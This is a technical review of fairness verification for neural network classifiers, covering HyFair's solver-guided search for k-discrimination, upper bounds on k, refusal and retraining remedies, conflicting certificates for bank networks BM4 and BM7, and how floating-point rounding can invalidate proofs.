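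Even without this randomness, harmless rewording can change an answer, so *Compared to What?* (2026) uses paraphrases as a baseline. Suppose replacing "man" with "woman" changes 12% of a model's answers, while paraphrasing the prompt changes 11%. Most of the apparent gender effect could then be ordinary sensitivity to wording. Without the baseline, collecting more samples would make the 12% figure more precise but would not show how much of it to attribute to gender.

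## Finding the largest k with a solver and random search

Akash and colleagues' tool, HyFair, looks for the person whom a network treats in the largest number of different ways. A solver first finds someone whose versions receive different outcomes, or proves that no such person exists. A random search then tries to find people with more clusters of outcomes.

### Why the solver stops at level 2

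Proving k-fairness requires k copies of the network, so the number of on/off variables grows with k. AC4, a census network with 221 hidden units, needs 442 of these variables at level 2 and 4,420 at level 20. Level 2 is already hard. In Akash and colleagues' first experiment, the MILP solver found an average of only 0.4 violations per run in AC4.

The number of copies grows faster when the leak is measured in bits. By Yasuoka and Terauchi's formula, checking that a program leaks at most 1, 2, 3 or 4 bits takes 3, 5, 9 or 17 copies, respectively. Because of this growth, they thought their results were unlikely to lead to practical verification.

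The copies are interchangeable, so we can require their scores to be in ascending order and check only that each score exceeds the previous one by more than ε. At level 20, this reduces the number of pairwise comparisons from 190 to 19. But the query still contains 20 copies of the network, and their hidden units make it slow.

### How HyFair searches

HyFair therefore uses the solver only for 2-discriminant cases, meaning people with at least one score gap above the tolerance. The search has five steps.

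1. Pick a random person from the dataset and give that person to the solver as a starting point for finding a 2-discriminant case.
2. Run the network on every protected combination for the person the solver returns, and count the clusters of scores.
3. If the count is a new record, save it. Otherwise, ask the solver for another case.
4. Choose a candidate for the next step. With a probability of at least 0.9 this is the current case, and otherwise it is a random person from the dataset.
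5. Accept or reject the candidate, then return to step 3 until time runs out.

The rule in step 5 is simulated annealing. The search always accepts a candidate with at least as many clusters as the current person. It accepts one with d fewer clusters with probability e^(−d/T), where the temperature T usually falls during the search. For example, it moves from 15 clusters to 13 with probability 37% at a temperature of 2, but only 2% at 0.5. Accepting some worse candidates early on helps the search leave an area where it can't improve further.

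Akash and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. The first is a random walk, which moves to a random neighbour of the current person and never rejects a move. The second also uses annealing, but usually proposes one of the current person's nearest neighbours.

In the printed algorithm, the annealing acceptance rule mostly decides where the solver starts. Unless the accepted candidate sets a record, the next step passes that person to the solver and continues with the solver's answer. The printed order of steps can also lose a record, because a random candidate with fewer clusters may replace the solver's new case before the algorithm saves it. This could make the reported k too small but never too large. The software may not have this problem.

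### What the searches found

The experiments covered 20 networks from Fairify's collection, 12 trained on census data and eight on bank data. Akash and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.05, limited each solver query to 100 seconds and ran each search for four hours. They averaged the results over ten runs.

Akash and colleagues first compared their MILP solver with Fairify, without any random search. The MILP solver found more counterexamples on 17 of the 20 networks. On AC2, another census network, it found 18.6 per run and took 2.7 seconds to find the first, while Fairify found 0.6 and took 75 seconds. Some of this advantage may come from an easier target, since the MILP solver needs only a score gap above 0.05, while Fairify looks for a label flip. They also found that Fairify's counterexamples tended to lie close together, while the MILP solver's came from different regions, which makes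 them better starting points for random search.

The random searches covered 18 networks because the solver found no case to start from in BM4 or BM7. The table compares the largest k from the solver alone with the largest k from two of the searches. The last three columns describe the annealing runs.

| Network | Solver alone | Random walk | Annealing | Cases found | Cases with the largest k | Time to largest k |
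|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC2 | 17.8 | 18.8 | 19.0 | 2,245 | 3.8 | 79 min |
| AC4 | 8.5 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 125 | 13.2 | 21 min |
| AC7 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 16.5 | 18 | 2.6 | 61 min |
| AC8 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 16.9 | 2,072 | 9.2 | 43 min |
| BM3 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 2,984 | 419.1 | 24 s |
| BM5 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1,605 | 25.4 | 8 min |

Annealing had the highest average, or tied for it, on 17 of the 18 networks, but it never beat the random walk by more than one cluster. It was ahead of the random walk on six networks, level on eleven and behind on one.

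We also can't tell how much the solver contributed, because all three searches used it. On AC4, annealing tried only about 137 candidates in four hours, or one every 105 seconds, so the solver probably ran up to its 100-second limit nearly every time. 91% of those candidates were violations, even though the solver alone had found hardly any. Running AC4 on ordinary people from the dataset might have worked just as well and been much faster, but testing that would have required a search without the solver.

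A comparison with DICE would also have been useful, since its gradient search is designed to maximise the same count. Monjezi and colleagues ran DICE on a different bank network with a tolerance of 0.025. It found an average of 8.9 clusters out of a possible nine and took about four seconds to reach that count from its starting input. HyFair's annealing took between 24 seconds and 16 minutes to reach nine clusters on BM1, BM2 and BM3. The networks and tolerances differ, so these times do not show which tool is better.

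### What a search proves about the largest k

Finding a person with 19 clusters proves that AC2 is k-discriminant at every level up to 19, but not that it is 20-fair, because someone the search never tried might have 20 clusters. The search therefore gives only a lower bound on k\*, the largest k over the whole domain, and cannot certify k-fairness.

Runs of the same method can all miss the same small region, so the maximum for AC2 may be higher than 19, even though all ten annealing runs stopped there. On BM5, the four-hour searches never found more than six clusters, although the solver alone had found nine in every run. The solver alone also had a higher average than annealing on AC7, AC8 and AC10. A developer should therefore keep the highest count from any method, rather than the result of the last or longest search.

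A lower bound gives the exact value of k\* when it reaches the highest possible value, which is 20 for the census networks and nine for the bank networks. Annealing reached this maximum in every run on nine of the 18 networks.

For the other networks, an upper bound would show how much higher k\* could be. Akash and colleagues do not give one, but a short derivation from the two-copy proof is possible when the network outputs a single score. Suppose a solver has proved that no two versions of the same person have scores more than D apart. If one person has k scores that are all more than ε apart, we can sort them from lowest to highest. There are k − 1 steps between neighbouring scores, and each step is larger than ε, so

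(k − 1)ε < D.

Therefore, k is at most D/ε, rounded up. For D = 0.30 and ε = 0.05, the limit is six outcomes. The scores 0.10, 0.16, 0.22, 0.28, 0.34 and 0.40 reach this limit.

If we instead count outcomes by fixed bins of width ε, the limit is one higher, because a range of scores can start near the end of one bin and finish near the beginning of another. With D = 0.30, the limit is seven. The scores 0.04, 0.06, 0.11, 0.16, 0.21, 0.26 and 0.31 occupy seven bins, although they span only 0.27.

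| Proved maximum gap D | Most outcomes pairwise more than 0.05 apart | Most bins of width 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.12 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.30 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.60 | 12 | 13 |

A proved gap of 0.30 therefore certifies 7-fairness under the pairwise rule and 8-fairness under the bin rule, and the proof uses two copies of the network instead of seven or eight. The upper limit of K still applies. If a search finds someone with four outcomes under the pairwise rule and the solver proves D = 0.30, k\* must be 4, 5 or 6.

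If the solver runs out of time, its bound on the maximum gap still limits k, provided that the encoding compares matching outputs. But this limit may be far too high. For example, a network that gives everyone either 0.40 or 0.70 has a maximum gap of 0.30 but only two outcomes. Ruling out a third outcome directly would take three copies of the network.

### Explaining where k is high

A developer also needs to know what the people with many clusters have in common. HyFair starts from a person with a high k and generates 5,000 similar people by making small changes. It counts the clusters for each and labels the top 5% as high and the rest as low. It then trains a decision tree to separate the two groups through a series of questions about their unprotected attributes.

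Each path through the tree that ends in the high group is a candidate rule. HyFair samples people who do not satisfy the rule, compares their average k with that of people who do, and keeps the rule if the difference is large enough. One rule for AC2 describes people who work between about 39 and 64 hours a week, are not married to a civilian spouse, are self-employed or work in the private sector or for the federal government, come from one of six listed countries, and have capital gains of at most 11,000 dollars.

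Akash and colleagues compared their rules with LIME, a widely used method that explains one prediction at a time. They ran LIME on all versions of a person and kept the attributes that the explanations shared. On AC2, people who satisfied HyFair's rules had 11.7 clusters on average, compared with 2.5 for people who did not. Changing the attributes identified with LIME reduced the count from 19 to 9.9, a drop of 9.1, which is almost the same as the difference of 9.2 between the two groups.

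HyFair's rules produced a larger drop than LIME's on 14 of the 18 networks, though on three of these the difference was only 0.1. The methods started from different people and changed different things, so the drops are not strictly comparable. HyFair's clearer advantage is that its rules usually describe a whole region rather than one person, although on four networks the reported coverage was no larger than LIME's.

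The rules show where k is high, but Akash and colleagues acknowledge that a decision tree can only divide people into box-shaped regions, and that its conditions may not be the cause of the discrimination. For example, hours of work might appear in a rule only because they correlate with another attribute that matters.

### Refusing queries and retraining

One simple remedy is to withhold automatic decisions from anyone who satisfies one of the rules. If the rules use only unprotected attributes, this treats everyone in a counterfactual set the same way. The other remedy is to retrain the network on discriminatory cases. Akash and colleagues tested each remedy alone and both together, using annealing to search the resulting networks. In the table, the share of candidates is the percentage of people tried in the search whose cases were violations.

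| Network | Version | Largest k | Average k | Cases found | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC2 | Original | 19.0 | 14.0 | 2,245 | 87.7% |
| AC2 | With refusals | 18.2 | 14.2 | 955 | 37.6% |
| AC2 | Retrained | 20.0 | 4.8 | 1,244 | 48.5% |
| AC2 | Retrained, with refusals | 19.5 | 5.2 | 836 | 37.8% |
| AC8 | Original | 16.9 | 12.3 | 2,072 | 57.0% |
| AC8 | With refusals | 16.0 | 11.7 | 857 | 24.1% |
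| AC8 | Retrained | 20.0 | 18.3 | 3,089 | 81.3% |
| AC8 | Retrained, with refusals | 20.0 | 18.4 | 3,135 | 82.4% |

Refusals reduced the largest k found on all 18 networks, often by less than one cluster, and reduced the number of cases on all but AC1. The two reductions can differ greatly in size. On AC12, refusals removed nearly all the violations the search could find, cutting the number of cases from 1,662 to about seven, but the worst that remained were almost as severe as before, with the largest k falling only from 20 to 19.2.

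Akash and colleagues nearly always report the same accuracy with and without the rules, but they do not report a refusal rate. Without it, readers cannot judge the rules, because a rule that refused everybody would remove every violation. Refusing people because of their native country, as the rule for AC2 does in part, could also be unlawful in hiring, since Title VII prohibits discrimination based on national origin.

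Retraining reduced the number of cases on 12 of the 18 networks and increased it on six. The largest k fell on four networks, stayed the same on eight and rose on six. Seven of the eight that stayed the same were already at the limit of 20 or 9, so their k could not have risen. One of the six increases in k, from 6 to 9 on BM5, is probably not real, because the solver alone had already found nine clusters in the original network.

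On AC2, retraining made the typical violation much milder, with 4.8 clusters instead of 14.0, while the largest k rose from 19 to 20. On AC8, every fairness measure got worse. The largest k rose, and the number of cases that reached it went from about nine to 1,255. The refusal rules did not help the retrained AC8, perhaps because they described where the original network had discriminated. Akash and colleagues believe that retraining creates new weaknesses, so a developer would have to search again and learn new rules. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on both networks, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed that AC8 had become less fair.

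*Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) extends the use of refusals with a tool called Remi. Remi trains a decision tree on pairs of people labelled by whether they get the same decision, so it does not use k. It can adjust attributes that depend on the protected one, such as relationship status when sex changes. One test used a small hiring program in which ethnicity affects college rank, and college rank affects hiring. Among 30,000 simulated applicants, changing ethnicity and adjusting college rank reversed 2,250 decisions. Remi learned 97 rules that covered 98% of these cases, and using such rules to withhold decisions left only two such cases.

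Results were weaker on neural networks, where refusals reduced discriminatory decisions by 40% to 70%, still more than the retraining methods in the comparison. Remi can pass refused cases to a person, which is probably the most practical use of such rules. But that person may also discriminate, and a fairness certificate for the network would not cover their decisions.

### Does k measure severity?

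The main argument for k is that it picks out a few violations to look at first. Only about four of the 2,245 violations on AC2 had 19 clusters, few enough to examine by hand. They are also hard to defend, because scores that could give one person 19 different outcomes depending on race, sex and age follow no sensible policy, whereas two outcomes might come from a single mistaken rule.

Such a high k also guarantees a wide score gap. If one person's scores occupy 19 bins of width 0.05, at least 17 whole bins lie between the lowest and highest occupied bins, so the lowest and highest scores differ by more than 0.85. The common objection that k ignores distance is therefore weak for the worst cases on AC2, though it matters much more when k is small.

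Ranking by k is less useful when many cases tie. On BM3, 419 of the 2,984 cases had the maximum of nine clusters. In Monjezi and colleagues' tests, more than 5,000 cases tied for the highest count on a bank network. With only nine age bands, k cannot separate these cases, so the developer needs another measure to choose among them.

The largest k also doesn't measure how many people are affected, which is a more serious omission. AC7 and AC8 have almost the same largest k, 16.5 and 16.9, but only 0.4% of the candidates tried on AC7 were violations, compared with 57% on AC8. These success rates, like those of other search tools, are not estimates for real applicants. Still, the difference is more than a hundredfold, so a lender with limited time should probably fix AC8 first.

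k also leaves out who loses. If we swapped the scores of black and white applicants throughout a network, every k would stay the same. If 89 of a person's 90 versions score 0.80 and one scores 0.10, k is only 2, whichever group has the low score. Akash and colleagues name a similar problem as a direction for future work, where a few marginalised groups receive unfavourable outcomes while the system appears fair to the majority.

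I would therefore use k to find cases worth examining, but not as the only measure of which network is worse or whether a repair has worked. The runs that count a person's clusters also show the widest gap, any change of label and the groups with the lowest scores, so reporting these takes almost no extra work.

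## When tools disagree about the same network

Akash and colleagues left two bank networks, BM4 and BM7, out of HyFair's random searches because, they say, they had certified both as 2-fair. At their tolerance, 2-fair means that no two versions of the same person have scores more than 0.05 apart. But when they ran Fairify on the same benchmark, it found an average of 0.6 discriminatory cases per run in BM4 and 8.4 in BM7, while their own MILP solver found none in either.

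The conflict is clearest for BM7. The highest number of clusters reached by any of Fairify's cases in a run averaged 5.2 across runs, so in at least one run Fairify found a person with six or more. That person's scores fall in at least six bins and therefore span more than 0.20, over four times the tolerance. A network that treats anyone this way is not 2-fair.

The evidence against BM4 is weaker. Every average number of cases in the table is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests five runs rather than the ten the paper mentions. One run with three cases and four runs with none would give exactly the mean and standard deviation reported for BM4. The BM4 cases also had only two clusters.

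### Verdicts in other papers

Three other papers test networks called BM4 and BM7, with age as the protected attribute. All of them report violations in both.

| Tool and run | Violations in BM4 | Violations in BM7 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairify, original run | 1 (in 37 parts) | 62 (in 124 parts) |
| Fairify, rerun for the FairQuant paper | 4 | 57 |
| FairQuant | 5,135 | 7,017 |
| PyCT | Found after 590 starting people | Found after 68 starting people |
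| Fairify, rerun for the HyFair paper | 0.6 per run | 8.4 per run |
| HyFair's MILP solver | None | None |

The differences among the positive counts are not a concern, because Fairify reports at most one violation for each part of the input space and checks the parts in random order, while FairQuant keeps splitting regions and testing pairs. Biswas and Rajan also ran two queries limited to particular groups of customers. They found violations in 9 of 92 and 10 of 108 parts for BM4, and in 157 of 544 and 285 of 986 parts for BM7.

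Finding a violation in BM7 hardly requires a solver. When Huang and colleagues randomly changed the ages of people in the dataset, BM7's label flipped for 1.42% of them, the highest rate among the eight bank networks. At that rate, about 70 random tests would find one violation on average. The rate for BM4 was 0%, and PyCT took ten hours to find a violation there.

But networks with the same name may not have the same weights. Akash and colleagues give accuracies for 18 of their 20 networks (all but BM4 and BM7), and all 18 differ from those in the Fairify paper. Their bank networks are 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points more accurate, while their census networks range from 3.4 points less accurate to 3.1 points more. Different test data or retraining could explain the differences. Kim and colleagues took their networks from Fairify but copied the accuracies from its paper, so their matching figures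 are not independent evidence that the weights match.

The age input differs too. Kim and colleagues used a two-valued age supplied with Fairify, so each person has only two versions and at most two clusters. HyFair found nine clusters in other bank networks, so its age input must have had at least nine values. The two papers therefore examined different input domains, and perhaps different networks. This makes the papers harder to compare, but it does not explain the conflict within the HyFair paper, where both tools presumably received the same 20 networks.

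### What could explain the conflict

Fairify looks for label flips and the MILP solver looks for score gaps, which could explain why they disagree about BM4. Two scores within the tolerance of each other can fall on opposite sides of the 0.50 threshold, which flips the label. They then also count as two clusters, because 0.50 is the edge of a bin. BM4 may therefore be 2-fair by the score-gap definition but violate equal labels. BM7's score gaps are too wide for it to be 2-fair by that definition.

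False alarms from Fairify are unlikely to explain the disagreement. Its heuristic pruning can change a network's outputs, but in Biswas and Rajan's run this step decided no part of BM4 and only four parts of BM7. At least 58 of the 62 violations in BM7 were therefore found with pruning that preserves the outputs. Heuristic pruning starts by default only after 100 seconds, and in the HyFair experiments Fairify found its first case after 6.5 seconds in BM4 and after an average of 24.1 seconds in BM7. HyFair also counts clusters by running the network on every version of a person, which would expose a false alarm.

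HyFair may encode BM4 incorrectly. Its published encoding compares the largest output of each copy, which can hide a label flip if the network has two outputs. Biswas and Rajan count inputs and outputs as units, whereas Kim and colleagues count only hidden units, so we can infer the number of outputs by subtraction. BM7 has 145 units, of which 16 are inputs and 128 are hidden, which leaves one output. BM4 has 318, of which 16 are inputs and 300 are hidden, which leaves two. Kim and colleagues describe all their networks as having one output, so they may have converted BM4 or overlooked its second output.

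BM7 has only one output, so this error cannot explain its certificate. The printed equations apply a ReLU to the final layer, which would hide a label flip only if the accepted version's raw score were at most 0.05, corresponding to a predicted probability of about 0.51. This could produce a false certificate for BM7 only if every flip in the network met that condition, which is unlikely.

The explanation that best fits the evidence is that a timeout was mistaken for a proof. The MILP solver found far fewer cases in larger networks. It averaged more than 12 cases per run in 13 of the 14 networks with up to 121 units, but never more than four in the six networks with 141 units or more. BM4 is the largest network. The solver took an average of 74 seconds to find its first case in AC7, which has the same number of units as BM7, and 64 seconds in BM8, which has 141 units. With a limit of 100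 seconds per query, it could easily find nothing in a slightly harder network.

Akash and colleagues describe their certification as "bounded to a time-out, and sensitive to seed selection", where the seed is the person from whom the solver starts. A completed proof covers everyone in the domain, so its result cannot depend on the seed. The sensitivity therefore suggests that some searches stopped early or covered only part of the domain. If the MILP query covered a narrower domain than Fairify's, the certificate for BM7 could be correct for that domain. The paper does not state the domain's limits, so only the solver's log could show what the search covered.

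Huang and colleagues are more careful with such results. When PyFair received 2,091 answers from its solver on GC4 without finding a violation, they recorded "no witness found" and warned that this does not prove the network fair. The warning was justified, because Fairify found violations in GC4.

### Checking a certificate

The quickest check is to replay a reported counterexample on the deployed network, which takes two runs. Biswas and Rajan have published their networks, datasets, verification code and results, including every counterexample. Anyone can run a BM7 counterexample on Biswas and Rajan's version of the network to see whether the labels differ and how far apart the scores are. But HyFair's paper does not link to its code or networks, so nobody can confirm from the published material that HyFair certified the same version.

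A replay can only refute a certificate. The solver's final upper bound on the score gap is more useful for confirming one. If the log for BM7 showed a bound above the tolerance, the solver would not have certified the network. Otherwise, the next step would be to compare the weights and input domains. Either way, we would still have to trust the solver, a large and complicated program.

Some verifiers remove the need for this trust by writing out a proof that a much simpler program can check. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) explains how this works for Marabou, the solver for ReLU networks. The proofs rely on Farkas's lemma, which says that if a set of linear constraints has no solution, we can multiply the constraints by suitable numbers and add them up to get an impossible statement, such as 0.4 ≤ 0.

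The hand proof that the hiring network accepts everyone with an interview score of 3 or more can be put in this form by assuming the opposite, o ≤ 0, and deriving a contradiction. If h₂ is on, multiplying the domain limits x₁ ≥ 3, x₂ ≤ 1 and x₃ ≤ 5 by 0.6, 0.6 and 0.16 and combining the results gives o ≥ 0.4, which contradicts the assumption. A similar calculation rules out the case in which h₂ is off. The solver has to find the multipliers, but the checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that the two cases cover every possibility.

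Marabou arranges such cases in a proof tree, adding a branch each time it splits a unit into on and off. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of units, so the proof for even a small network may need a lot of memory.

The checker must also be reliable. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding can affect it too. Researchers have therefore used another language, Imandra, to check Marabou's proofs. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* reports the first certified (proved correct) checker for neural network verification and calls for similar checkers for other solvers. DeepGemini already uses Marabou for fairness, so in principle it could supply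 checkable proofs for two-copy queries. HyFair's MILP solver and Fairify's Z3 would need their own checkers.

### When rounding breaks a proof

Even a correct proof may not apply to the software that makes the decisions. Most proofs treat a network's values as exact real numbers, but computers round the result of each operation. A small network built for the purpose shows how this can create discrimination. Let z be a protected attribute with values 0 and 1, and let

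h₁ = ReLU(z + 16,777,216)

h₂ = ReLU(z)

o = h₁ − 16,777,216 − h₂.

The network accepts people whose score o is above −0.5. In exact arithmetic, o is 0 for both groups, so a solver would certify the network. But single precision, a common number format for neural networks, cannot represent 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216. The software therefore calculates 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 − 1 = −1 for someone with z = 1 and rejects them, but accepts everyone with z = 0.

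The order of operations also matters. If the software first combines −16,777,216 and −h₂, it rounds that sum as well. The two errors cancel, and both groups are accepted. The same weights can therefore be fair on one computer and unfair on another. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) identifies precision and the order of operations as the main ways floating-point arithmetic undermines proofs about deployed networks.

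Such errors also affect networks that nobody designed to fail. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) efficiently found inputs to a trained network that contradicted a complete verifier's claims of robustness. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results. They conclude that a verifier must account for rounding both in the network and in its own calculations. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) studies certificates for networks as they run in floating-point arithmetic, using Lipschitz bounds, which limit how much an output can change for a given change in the input.

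This research concerns robustness, but the same problem arises in fairness proofs. A score-gap certificate can allow for rounding by leaving a margin. If the proved bound is 0.04 and the tolerance is 0.05, rounding would have to add 0.01 to the gap to invalidate the certificate, which is unlikely in a small network with ordinary weights. An equal-label certificate has no margin, because the smallest error can move a score across the threshold, as happens in the hiring network to the man whose exact score is 0.

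### What a certificate should state

The dispute over BM7 would be easy to settle if the certificate came with the details below.

| Item | What to state | What the HyFair paper gives for BM7 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The network file, or a hash that identifies it | The network's name |
| Input domain | The range of every input, whether fractions are allowed, and any excluded combinations | No ranges |
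| Protected attributes | Their names and values, and whether several can change at once | No list for the bank data, though probably age in nine bands |
| Definition | Equal labels or a score gap, and how to treat a score exactly at the threshold | A score gap, with an encoding that compares the largest outputs |
| Tolerance | The number, and whether it applies to raw scores or probabilities | 0.05 in the predicted score |
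| Solver status | Whether the solver finished, its final bound, and the arithmetic it assumed | No violation found, with a limit of 100 seconds per query |
| Undecided share | The part of the domain without a proof or a counterexample, and how it was measured | None |

The undecided share matters even when a tool has found violations, because it shows how much of the domain remains unresolved. For BM7, Kim and colleagues certify equal labels between two age groups for 83.65% of the input domain and leave 16.34% undecided. Since one counterexample can leave a small region undecided, the network may treat many people in that 16.34% fairly.
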